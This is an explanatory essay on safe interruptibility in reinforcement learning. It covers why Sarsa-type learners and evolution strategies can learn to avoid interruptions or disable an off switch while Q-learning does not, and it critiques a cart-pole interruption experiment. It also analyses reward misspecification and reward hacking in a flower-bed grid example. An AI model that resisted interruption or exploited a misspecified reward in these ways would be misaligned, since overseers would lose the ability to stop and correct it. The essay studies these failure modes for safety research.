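A person who overrides a learning agent's actions also changes the experience it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it back in. Those trips earn nothing, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody changed the reward for either task. An agent might also learn to disable its stop button if it could reach it.

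*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" in a broader sense, to mean that people can pause, redirect, stop or reverse an AI agent at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Developers can provide part of this by building the override outside the agent. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from repeated interruptions.

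### The definition

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. Three things describe it:

- I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption.
- π_INT is the interruption policy, which chooses the actions during an interruption. It might stop a robot or move it away from a cliff.
- θ is the probability that the agent obeys when an interruption is called for. It changes over time according to a schedule.

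If the agent's own policy is π, it executes action a in state s with probability

θI(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a|s)

The schedule starts with θ below 1 because an agent that always obeyed might never try some actions. θ must approach 1 so that the agent eventually obeys almost every time.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function I and any interruption policy π_INT, there is an interruption schedule rising to 1 under which the agent's own policy becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. The test compares what the agent's own policy and the optimal policy would each earn without further interruption, starting from each situation the interrupted agent actually reaches. The difference must shrink to zero or, in a weaker version of the definition, its average over time must.

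Such an agent has no learned tendency to avoid or seek interruptions, and it does not prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, to future work, because the operator would want the agent to secure its work beforehand. The definition also does not cover how well an agent performs after it regains control. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026), temporary overrides made simulated drones more likely to collide after control returned to a policy with a memory of past observations.

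### Unlimited exploration

The agent must execute every action in every state infinitely often, while its own policy gradually becomes greedy. Orseau and Armstrong show that an epsilon-greedy agent can do this with

ε = c/√n(s) and θ = 1 − c′/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, and c and c′ are constants above 0 and no greater than 1. Suppose every step calls for an interruption. With m actions, the agent still executes any given action with probability at least

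ε(1 − θ)/m = cc′/(m·n(s))

Adding this up over all visits gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but very slowly. With two actions and c = c′ = 1, a million visits to a state guarantee only about seven tries of an action on average. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so faster schedules may work in practice.

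### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Orseau and Armstrong use a small example with a discount of 0.5. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0, and interruptions force the agent to take b. Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a and has a value of 2, compared with 1.8 for always taking b in state 1.

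Suppose a tabular learner already has the optimal values. In state 1, these are 2 for a and 1.9 for b. In state 2, they are 2 for a and 1 for b. An operator now forces b on 90% of visits to state 2. The table below shows the average target for taking a in state 1, ignoring exploration.

| Learner | Next action used in the target | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
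| Sarsa | The one the agent executes | 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.55 |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

Sarsa's estimate for a falls below its estimate for b, so the agent learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. Staying is the better choice while the interruptions last, because an agent that keeps choosing a earns at most 1.75 if the operator forces b at least half the time. But Sarsa fails the test because staying would earn 0.2 less than the optimal policy if the interruptions stopped, and more training does not shrink that difference.

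Q-learning passes because interruptions affect only which action the agent executes. Given the state and the executed action, the probabilities of each reward and next state are the same with or without an operator. Q-learning's target uses only the reward and next state from the experience, so interruptions don't change the average target for any table entry. The usual convergence result for tables therefore still applies with unlimited exploration.

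Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, computes its target with a next action drawn from the agent's own epsilon-greedy policy, even if the operator forces a different one. As exploration shrinks, this target approaches Q-learning's, and Safe Sarsa, like Q-learning, is safely interruptible.

The argument for Q-learning depends on updating the action that the agent executed. If the program instead recorded action *a* whenever the agent chose it, even when an interruption forced a different action, the forced rewards of 0 would lower the estimate for *a* in state 2 to at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1. The value of *a* in state 1 would then be at most 1.55, and Q-learning would also learn to stay. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had to make a small change to their Q-learning program in *AI Safety Gridworlds* for this reason.

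### Off switches and whisky

Leike and colleagues designed two small grid environments with opposing requirements. In Off-Switch, the agent loses 1 per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal. On the way, it must pass through a cell where an interruption occurs with probability 0.5 and holds it in place until the episode ends. The agent can prevent the interruption by first taking a detour to press a button, which the designer does not want it to do.

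In Whisky-Gold, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the gold. Drinking a flask of whisky on the direct route gives it another 5 but makes 90% of its later actions random. Here the designer wants the agent to take the change in its actions into account and walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues explained how different learners respond to interruption by whether they were on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not predict the response. Safe Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy but responds like Q-learning. They attributed the response to the objective that an algorithm solves.

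Their model adds one function to a Markov decision process, giving the probability of each executed action for a given policy and state. The function can represent an operator, a damaged motor or the effects of whisky. When the agent always executes the action it chooses, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning lead to the same optimal policies. When something changes its actions, they can lead to different ones:

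- Q-learning solves the Bellman optimality equation, which contains no term for the change. Its solution is the optimal policy for a world where the agent's choices always take effect.
- Virtual Sarsa looks for a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values, computed as if its choices always took effect. This gives the same solution.
- Ordinary Sarsa uses the values of the executed actions. It accounts for changes to later actions but not for a change to the action it is choosing now. It can therefore learn to avoid places where an operator intervenes.
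- An evolution strategy tries out variations of a policy and favours those that earn more in total. It can learn any behaviour that pays, including choosing differently in the current state to avoid triggering an override.

Langlois and Everitt proved that the tabular versions of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to these solutions if the agent keeps executing every action in every state. Ordinary Sarsa's objective, however, may have no solution. Suppose an agent has three actions and a discount of 0.9. The first action earns 2 and ends the episode, the second earns −2 and ends it, and the third earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The operator replaces the third action with the second only if the policy is certain to choose the third. If the policy is not certain to choose it, the third action is worth more than 2, so the greedy policy chooses it with certainty. The operator then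 intervenes, which lowers the third action's value to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the policy is no longer greedy.

The experiments tested four learners on versions of both environments, with 15 runs per learner and 10⁸ training steps, though the paper's appendix gives 10 runs of 10⁷ steps. The Whisky-Gold version used a smaller grid. Wandering loses less reward on a small grid, so the random actions were biased away from the gold.

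| Learner | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The learners that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, while the others disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Q-learning valued the position after the flask as if the agent would walk straight to the gold, just as it valued the corridor as if nobody would stop the agent there. Virtual Sarsa's result in Off-Switch was less steady than it looks in the table. Late in training, the probability of disabling the switch rose, and individual runs moved back and forth between disabling it and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed step size of 0.1 probably caused this.

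No learner behaved as intended in both environments, because each one treated changed actions the same way wherever they occurred. A designer can get both behaviours by deciding case by case which action to record. If a Q-learning program records the chosen action after the agent has drunk the whisky, the randomness becomes part of how the world responds, and the agent learns to avoid the flask. If it records the executed action during interruptions, the agent ignores them. The learner cannot infer which changes the designer wants it to ignore.

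Langlois and Everitt also tested a supervisor who checked the agent's policy in simulation, and the learners' behaviour again matched their objectives.

The number of steps in the target also affects how a learner responds to interruption. Leike and colleagues used one-step targets for their Q-learning program because three-step targets quickly taught it to avoid the whisky. A longer target includes rewards that the agent earned after its actions had changed. Eligibility traces can bring in the same information, so the one-step results may not apply to a learner that uses them.

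### What changes with linear values

All these proofs are for tabular learners. A table entry settles at the average of its own targets, however often the learner updates other entries. But a linear learner's projected fixed point depends on how often it updates each state, unless its features can represent the correct values. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that interruptions can cause a learner to update some state–action pairs more often than others.

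We can calculate the effect in the two-state example with its single feature (1 in A, 2 in B) and a discount of 0.5. Divided by the step size, the updates in A and B are 1 and −3w. If a share p of the updates takes place in A, the average is p − 3(1 − p)w, which is zero at

w = p / (3(1 − p))

Raising p from 1/2 to 2/3 doubles the weight from 1/3 to 2/3, although the rewards, transitions and features are the same.

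An operator can cause this shift. In this example, the agent has a second action, with its own weight, that earns 1 less than the ordinary action in A and earns −1 in B, but otherwise has the same effect. The operator forces this action on half of the visits to B. The agent still visits A and B equally often, but it executes the ordinary action twice as often in A as in B, so p is 2/3 for that action's weight. The forced action has a lower estimate at the fixed point, so its estimate is never the maximum in Q-learning's target. The table shows the result for other interruption rates, again ignoring exploration. The last column is the root-mean-square error with both states weighted equally.

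| Visits to B interrupted | p | Weight | Estimates for A and B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67, 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.33, 2.67 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 3.33 | 3.33, 6.67 | 4.47 |

The true values are 1.33 for A and 0.67 for B in every row, and a tabular Q-learner would find them. For the linear learner, moderate interruption happens to reduce the error slightly. At 75% interruption, its estimate for B exceeds 2, the largest return possible at this discount. If the operator interrupts a share h of the visits to B, the weight's fixed point is 1/(3(1 − h)). Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires the agent to obey with a probability that approaches 1. If the operator called for an interruption on every visit to B, meeting that requirement would make h approach 1, and the fixed point would grow without limit.

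Discarding the interrupted steps would not help, because they never updated the ordinary action's weight. Fitting the weight to complete uninterrupted returns would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the best-fitting weight under the same sampling still rises from 0.53 with no interruptions to 1.05 at 90% interruption.

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition of safe interruptibility, for several agents learning together. It requires unlimited exploration and an update that does not depend on interruptions, given the current estimates, state and executed action. Linear Q-learning's update also meets the second requirement. This ensures that interruptions cannot change the solution when values are stored in a table, but when the features cannot represent the correct values, interruptions can still change the solution by altering how often each update occurs.

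### How interruptions can change the greedy action

In the two-state example, the forced action always looks worse, so the greedy policy stays the same. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) presents a problem where the sampling distribution alone determines which actions look best. Rewards are not discounted. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode 99% of the time, while action b gives −10 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a gives −35 and action b gives 30, and both end the episode. The agent should therefore take a in state 1 and b in state 2.

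Action a has a single weight for both states, with a feature of 1 in state 1 and 1.25 in state 2. Action b has a separate weight in each state. Now let p be the share of action a's updates that take place in state 1. Solving for the fixed point gives these estimates:

| p | State 1: a, b | State 2: a, b | Correct greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.4, 20 | 13.0, 30 | State 2 only |
| 0.5 | 22.1, 20 | 27.6, 30 | Both |
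| 0.6 | 34.9, 33.6 | 43.6, 30 | State 1 only |
| 0.7 | 49.0, 51.3 | 61.3, 30 | Neither |
| Right values | 100.3, 20 | −35, 30 | Both |

Santos and colleagues found that Q-learning chose correctly in both states only when p was between about 0.48 and 0.52. When p was above about 0.65, it chose wrongly in both.

They did not study interruptions, but the same arithmetic shows how a well-meant override could backfire. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of action a in the two states, so p is 0.5 and the greedy policy is correct. An operator then starts blocking a third of the attempts to take a in state 2, because it loses 35 there. This raises p to 0.6, and the greedy policy now takes a in state 2. Blocking four attempts in seven raises p to 0.7, and the greedy policy is then wrong in both states. These errors arise because the operator has removed some of the bad outcomes that kept the shared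 weight low. With a table, blocking some attempts would only slow down learning about that action.

### Exact and nearly exact features

If the features can express the optimal action values exactly, the average error at those values is zero for every state and action, so these values remain a fixed point of one-step Q-learning however interruptions change the sampling distribution. The tabular prediction may still fail if the weights diverge or settle on another solution, as they can in Baird's counterexample and in Mehta and Meyn's two-state problem.

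Features that can almost represent the true values do not offer the same protection. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) gives an example with two states, where each step leads to either state with equal probability. The discount is 0.99, and the true values of the first and second states are 1 and 1.05. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so a weight of 1 gives the first value exactly and misses the second by only 0.001. Yet when the share of updates made in the first state is close to 71%, the fixed point's error can be arbitrarily large. If the feature were exactly 1 and 1.05, the fixed point would give the true values for any share of updates at which it is unique.

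A small fitting error on uninterrupted data therefore does not show that a learner will be unaffected by interruptions. The designer can estimate the effect in advance by solving for the fixed point twice, once with the usual share of updates in each state and once with the share expected under interruption.

### Separating the two effects

Interruptions can therefore affect a linear learner through its targets and its sampling distribution. If the operator's interruption rate is known, the program can partly correct the sampling by giving each uninterrupted update more weight. In the two-state example with half of the visits to B interrupted, counting each of the ordinary action's updates in B twice restores the weight of 1/3. This correction becomes impractical as the interruption rate approaches 1, because the few remaining updates need enormous weights. It also does not correct for interruptions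 that change which states the agent visits.

An experiment can measure the two effects separately by training Safe Sarsa with and without interruptions, and ordinary Sarsa with the same interruptions. Safe Sarsa's target never uses the forced action, so a lasting difference between its two policies points to the change in sampling. Ordinary Sarsa adds the effect of the target. The separation is imperfect because Safe Sarsa and ordinary Sarsa may visit different states as their policies diverge.

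An interrupted learner should be compared with an uninterrupted learner that has the same features, not only with the optimal policy. In Santos and colleagues' problem, a learner with p = 0.4 chooses wrongly in state 1 before anyone interrupts it. If it were compared only with the optimal policy, that mistake could look like a response to the operator.

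## Running the experiment on an interrupted cart-pole learner

In 2016 and 2017, Richard Möhn compared interrupted and uninterrupted linear learners on the cart-pole task. Möhn first concluded that interruptions pushed the cart to the left. After two researchers pointed out flaws in the method, Möhn collected about ten times as much data and published a second report that consists mostly of open questions.

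### The set-up

In the standard task, described on Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the cart starts within 0.05 of the centre and the agent earns 1 for every step. The episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 from the centre. OffSwitchCartpole, a safety environment from OpenAI's Gym library, has the same physics but interrupts the learner whenever the cart moves more than 1.0 to the right of the centre. The interruption gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, and the learner's observation includes a signal for it.

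Möhn trained Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning in both environments. *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, the second report, lists these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Features | Third-order Fourier basis (cosine waves over the four state variables) |
| Trace parameter λ | 0.9 |
| Discount | 0.99 for Sarsa, 0.999 for Q-learning |
| Exploration | Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 |
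| Step size | 0.001 at first, with the AlphaBounds schedule |
| Ties between actions | Broken at random |
| Training | At least 156 rounds of 200 episodes, each with at most 500 steps |

AlphaBounds, a rule by William Dabney and Andrew Barto, lowers the step size when an update would overshoot its target. Every round started with all weights at 0, so the rounds were separate repetitions of the same training. The 156 rounds gave each combination of learner and environment up to 15.6 million time steps. Möhn recorded the cart's position at every step and checked that the learners came to balance the pole in almost every round.

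### The counting error

In *Outdated*, Möhn's first report, interrupted Sarsa spent four to six times as many time steps left of the centre as uninterrupted Sarsa. For Q-learning, the factor was two to three. Möhn's December 2016 version used only 16 training rounds per condition. Möhn later added "Outdated" to the title.

Möhn had counted the steps the cart spent on each side of the centre, leaving out those beyond 1.0. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the theory of safe interruptibility, objected that this could make even a perfectly interruptible learner look biased. Suppose two carts follow the same policy, and each spends 50 steps on the left and 50 on the right, then crosses 1.0. One cart is interrupted there, which ends its episode with a count of 50 to 50. The other continues beyond 1.0, comes back, and spends another 100 steps between 0 and 1.0, which makes its count 50 to 150. The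 interrupted cart seems biased towards the left by comparison, although the two behaved identically until the crossing.

Patrick LaVictoire suggested stopping the count in both conditions once the cart crosses 1.0, a correction that Möhn describes in a comment under the username rmoehn. With this change, the effect was no longer obvious. The table shows five sets of results that Möhn added to the first report. Each number is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of steps on the right to steps on the left, so −1 means twice as many steps on the left.

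| Set | Sarsa, uninterrupted | Sarsa, interrupted | Q-learning, uninterrupted | Q-learning, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.75 | −2.86 | 0.19 | −1.58 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −2.05 | −0.17 | −1.14 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −1.82 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.26 | −1.07 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −1.37 | 0.29 | 0.68 | −0.71 |

Interrupted Sarsa was further left than uninterrupted Sarsa in three sets and further right in two. Without interruptions, Sarsa's ratio of right to left steps ranged from about 0.15 to 1.7, so chance alone could produce differences as large as the one Möhn first reported. The first set also had uneven amounts of data, with 18,374 time steps in the count for uninterrupted Q-learning and about 170,000 in each of the other three.

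The early learners had another source of asymmetry. All weights started at 0, so the first choices were ties, and the program always broke ties in favour of the same action. Möhn found that this made the cart's movements lopsided and switched to random tie-breaking for the second report.

### What the revision found

The second report replaced the left and right counts with the mean and standard deviation of the cart's position, and again excluded every step after a crossing.

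| Learner | Condition | Mean position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | Uninterrupted | −0.056 | 0.450 |
| Sarsa | Interrupted | −0.116 | 0.374 |
| Q-learning | Uninterrupted | −0.074 | 0.485 |
| Q-learning | Interrupted | −0.160 | 0.394 |

Both interrupted learners were further left on average, by 0.06 and 0.09, and both moved over a narrower range. In a working note, Möhn suggested that interruptions limited the variance rather than shifting the whole distribution left. Möhn drew no firm conclusion and listed programming errors among the possible explanations.

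The results called for caution partly because they took so long to settle. The distribution of positions for Q-learning stayed fairly stable for six million time steps and then started changing again. A round contains at most 100,000 steps, so 60 rounds were not enough to give a stable answer.

The negative means in the uninterrupted condition do not show a preference for the left, because ignoring steps after a crossing removes more of the right side than of the left. A reader of the first report asked what a purely random movement would give. Consider many random walks that start at 0 and are equally likely to step either way. If each walk stops on reaching 1.0, the average position of all the walks, including the stopped ones, stays at 0. When a share c has stopped, the average position m of the others must therefore satisfy

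c × 1 + (1 − c) × m = 0, so m = −c / (1 − c)

The remaining walks average −0.053 when 5% have stopped and −0.111 when 10% have stopped. A learned policy does not move the cart at random, but a small share of crossings could produce means of the size that Möhn measured.

The cut applies to both conditions, so it makes them differ only if the learners cross at different rates or times. In a random walk, larger steps lead to more crossings, a lower mean and a wider spread. Möhn's interrupted learners had a lower mean but a narrower spread, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Counting the crossings in each condition would be a better test.

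### Why the study does not test the theory

In Orseau and Armstrong's theory, an interruption replaces the agent's action but leaves Q-learning's target unchanged, whereas in OffSwitchCartpole it changes the target by ending the episode. At a discount of 0.99, a cart that will balance indefinitely has a value of 100. If a push takes it past 1.0, the target is about 100 in the ordinary environment but 0 in OffSwitchCartpole, because no further rewards follow. Q-learning and Sarsa both use this target, so a leftward shift in Q-learning would not contradict the theorem.

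The interruption effectively shortens the track. The cart can normally move between −2.4 and 2.4, but the interruption lowers the right-hand limit to 1.0, which moves the middle of the track from 0 to −0.7. A learner that merely keeps away from both ends would move left. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the learner treats interruption differently from any other way of ending the episode.

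The study departs from the theory in other ways. The proofs require finitely many states and unlimited exploration, but cart-pole's states are continuous and each learner had 200 episodes. OffSwitchCartpole also interrupts at every crossing from the start, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that interrupting with certainty in some situations can prevent convergence to the optimal policy. Q-learning's guarantee applies to one-step updates, but Möhn's Q-learning used traces.

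The two conditions are also hard to compare because the interrupted learner never gained experience to the right of 1.0 and had fewer steps to learn from whenever an episode ended early. Ignoring steps after a crossing corrects the measurement but not this difference in training. The two algorithms also had different discounts, so their results do not show which one responds more strongly to interruption.

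The interrupted learner also had twice as many weights. The code for the first report plots the interrupted learner's values from weights 513 to 1,024, while the uninterrupted learner has only 512 weights. This suggests one block of weights for ordinary observations and another for observations with the interruption signal. If so, the extra block applies only when the episode is already ending. If the target at that point is the reward alone, the extra block would have little or no effect on how the cart moves. An experimenter should still check whether it does, because a mistake in handling the last step would affect only the interrupted condition.

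### Choosing the hypothesis and the intervention

"Interruptions influence behaviour" is too vague to test, because any difference could support it. A better hypothesis would include the measure, the direction and the smallest difference that matters. For example, interrupted Sarsa might keep the cart, on average, at least 0.05 further left than uninterrupted Sarsa before the first crossing. The experimenter should write the hypothesis down before looking at the results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns about designer bias, and the findings in Möhn's first report were what Möhn had expected.

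Testing the theory requires a program that replaces actions without ending the episode. When the cart passes 1.0, a fixed controller could take over with a probability that starts below 1 and rises during training, and bring the cart back. The learner would update the value of the action that the controller executed. Möhn proposed a similar follow-up. With one-step targets, the tabular theory then predicts a lasting shift in ordinary Sarsa but not in Q-learning or Safe Sarsa, so a lasting shift in Q-learning or Safe Sarsa would suggest that the change in sampling was responsible.

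Möhn noted in May 2018 that the safety environments had disappeared from the Gym website, so experimenters now have to build the environment themselves. A few lines of code around an ordinary cart-pole simulation can recreate the boundary.

### Matching the features and choosing baselines

Both learners should have the same features, number of weights, step sizes and rules for breaking ties. If the interrupted learner observes an interruption signal, the uninterrupted learner should have the same input, always switched off. Both should also train for the same number of episodes and the same total number of updates.

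The program must also distinguish termination, such as a fallen pole, from truncation at the time limit. Gymnasium reports the two separately. The cart could have kept balancing the pole after truncation, so the target should still include the next value estimate. Otherwise, the learner receives the same target for reaching step 500 as for dropping the pole.

The main baseline is a group of uninterrupted learners. Comparing it with a second uninterrupted group that uses new random seeds shows how large a difference can arise by chance, and Möhn's five sets suggest that it may be large. Another control moves the boundary to −1.0. If interruptions cause the shift, it should change direction. A shift that stays on the left would point to an asymmetry in the program, such as the old tie-breaking rule.

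*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends comparing learners with a random policy and an ideal one. For cart-pole, Christian Kamm suggested a linear-quadratic regulator to Möhn. Engineers calculate this kind of controller from an approximate model of the physics. The regulator does not learn, so interruptions during training cannot affect it.

### Measuring both policies under the same conditions

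Möhn measured the carts during training, when only one group was being interrupted. A cleaner method is to freeze the weights after training, turn off exploration and interruptions, and run both policies from the same starting positions in ordinary cart-pole. This also matches the definition of safe interruptibility more closely.

Positions beyond 1.0 still need separate treatment if the interrupted learner has never been there. The experimenter can report behaviour before and after the first crossing of 1.0 separately, along with the share of episodes that cross. For behaviour before the crossing, episodes have to be cut off by the same rule in both conditions.

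Deleting steps from the training data, unlike ignoring them in the measurement, can create a new bias. In an example from *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, action *b* is worth γ/2 and action *a* is worth γ/3. Some episodes that begin with action *a* reach an interrupted state, while the rest are worth more than average. Deleting every interrupted episode leaves only the better outcomes, which raises the estimate for *a* to 2γ/3. With a discount γ of 0.9, the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, above the 0.45 for *b*. The agent then chooses *a* and ends up in the interrupted state more often.

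### Counting rounds instead of time steps

The standard deviations in Möhn's results describe how far the carts moved, not the uncertainty in the means, which depends on the number of independent repetitions. Time steps within a round are not independent because they share the same weights and follow one another closely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, treats each training seed as one repetition for the same reason.

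For Q-learning, the difference between the two means was 0.087. If each condition had 10 million independent time steps, this would be more than 400 standard errors, an overwhelming result. At the other extreme, suppose the cart stayed in one place throughout each round and all the variation was between rounds. With 156 rounds in each condition, the standard error would be

√(0.394² + 0.485²) / √156 = 0.05

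The same difference would then be only 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. The true figure is somewhere in between, and the mean position in each round would be enough to calculate it.

Möhn's number of rounds was a reasonable choice. *Position* (2024) found that bootstrap confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the results, were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Experiments often use far fewer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites an analysis of an Atari benchmark in which comparing average scores from five runs per game gave false positives more than half the time.

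An experimenter can estimate the number of rounds in advance. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how it relates to the chance of missing a real difference or reporting a false one. For a standard test at the 5% level, an 80% chance of detecting a difference d needs roughly

15.7 × σ² / d² rounds per condition

where σ is the standard deviation of the round means. To detect a difference of 0.06 with σ = 0.2, the experimenter needs about 175 rounds per condition. With σ = 0.1, about 44 are enough. A short pilot study can provide an estimate of σ, but its rounds should not count towards the final result.

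Using the same seeds in both conditions can reduce the number of rounds needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that pairing helps when results for the same seed are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. In cart-pole, the correlation may be weak, since a single different push can send two carts along different paths. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests separate seeds for the agent and the environment, which at least gives both learners the same starting positions.

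For paired results, *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses a permutation test. If interruptions had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test tries every combination of signs and finds the share whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. With each of Möhn's five sets treated as a pair, that share is 69% for Sarsa and 50% for Q-learning, so these data provide almost no evidence of a shift. Even if all five differences had pointed the same way, the share would have been 2 in 32, or about 6%.

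The experiment's report should give an interval for the difference and show the result of every round. The economics survey describes the interquartile mean, which makes comparisons of typical performance more stable by dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the runs before averaging. But in a safety experiment, a few rounds in which the learner strongly avoids interruption may be the most important finding, and this average could hide them.

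### Inspecting the weights

A single weight in a Fourier basis is not very informative, because it scales a wave that covers the whole track. In the first study, Möhn therefore averaged the action values over the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and its angular velocity, and plotted them against the cart's position. With interruptions, the peak of the average curve was slightly further left. Möhn called the Q-learning values "insanely high", and the relative differences between the two actions were small. The learners in this study had no discount. In the second study's setting, the experimenter can check the values against hard limits of 100 for Sarsa and 1,000 for Q-learning.

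These averages include combinations of speed and angle that a balancing cart never reaches. A more useful check compares the two learners' action gaps (right minus left) on a sample of states that both visit.

The features can also show how far an interruption's effect spreads. Möhn's program scaled cart positions from −2.5 to 2.5. Suppose the other three variables are in the middle of their ranges and all features have the same step size. For the same action, an update at one position changes the estimate at another position, a distance D away, by the following share of its local effect:

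[ 1 + cos(πD/5) + cos(2πD/5) + cos(3πD/5) ] / 4

If an interruption at 1.0 lowers the estimate there by 1, it also lowers the estimate by 0.84 at 0.5 and by 0.45 at the centre, and raises it by 0.08 at −1.0. If the last push was to the right, a one-step update makes pushing right look worse at the centre too, where no interruption ever happens. With λ = 0.9, the trace also passes part of the error to earlier pushes in both directions, so the net effect on the action gap is harder to predict.

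The uninterrupted learner's updates beyond 1.0 also change its values to the left of 1.0. Möhn thought it might be enough for the two learners to agree on values up to 1.0, but with these features they may differ there simply because only one of them has data from beyond 1.0. Repeating the experiment with tile coding, whose updates stay local, would show how much of any shift comes from the cosine features.

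## Testing what happens when the reward leaves out something that matters

The cart-pole agent earned 1 for every step, wherever the cart was, so its reward gave it no reason to prefer one side of the track. If the designer cared which side the cart was on, the reward left out something that mattered. Linear rewards make such omissions easy to study because researchers can trace a missing weight from the reward to every action value.

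### Successor features

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of reward features φ(s,a), such as 1 for every step or 1 for entering the goal:

r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a)

The reward features φ describe what the designer pays for. They can differ from the learner's value features, x(s,a). If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the reward features at successive steps, the action value under a policy π is

Qπ(s,a) = expected value of [ θ·φ₁ + γθ·φ₂ + γ²θ·φ₃ + … ]
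= θ · expected value of [ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]
= θ·ψπ(s,a)

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call ψπ(s,a) the successor features. Each entry is the expected discounted total of one reward feature. Successor features obey a Bellman equation in which φ takes the place of the reward, so an agent can learn them by the usual methods.

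In the two-state example, let one reward feature mark leaving A and the other mark leaving B. Starting from A, the successor features are (4/3, 2/3), and the reward weights (1, 0) give a value of 4/3, as before. If the reward for leaving B changes to −1, the weights become (1, −1), and the new value of 2/3 can be computed without further learning.

If the designer omits a feature from the reward, its weight is 0 in the reward and so in every policy's action values. The resulting error in a policy's value is the weight the feature should have had times the feature's expected total under that policy. Neither more training nor better value features can reduce this error.

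### A flower bed that nobody listed

A robot moves on a grid with two rows of three cells. It starts at the top left, and its goal is at the top right, with a flower bed in the cell between them. The robot can go through the bed in two steps or around it in four. The designer gives a reward of −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the goal, but forgets to include a penalty of 5 for entering the bed. The discount factor is 0.9.

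| | Straight through | Around |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted steps | 1.9 | 3.439 |
| Discounted goal total | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Discounted entries into the bed | 1 | 0 |
| Value under the written reward | 7.10 | 3.85 |
| Value under the intended reward | 2.10 | 3.85 |

The robot goes straight through the bed. The omission would be harmless if the intended penalty for entering the bed were less than 3.25, the difference between the two written values. Above that, the loss grows with the penalty, while the robot's behaviour stays the same.

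The value weights can be misleading here. Suppose the learner scores the first move with a constant and a feature that is 1 if the move enters the bed. The bed feature then has a weight of +3.25 in the value estimate because entering the bed brings the goal closer, even though the bed has a weight of 0 in the written reward.

In this grid, one crossing can do only as much harm as one entry. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which optimising a reward that covers only some of the relevant attributes drives the person's utility arbitrarily low. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that the result applies where each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last and requires giving up more of the others.

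### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if some pair of policies satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, the agent can raise its written return by switching to a policy with a lower intended return. The flower-bed rewards are hackable because they rank the two routes in opposite orders.

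Some omissions pass this test. In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each cleaned room is worth 1. If the written reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two choices in the opposite order from the person's preferences. If it covers only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the other two.

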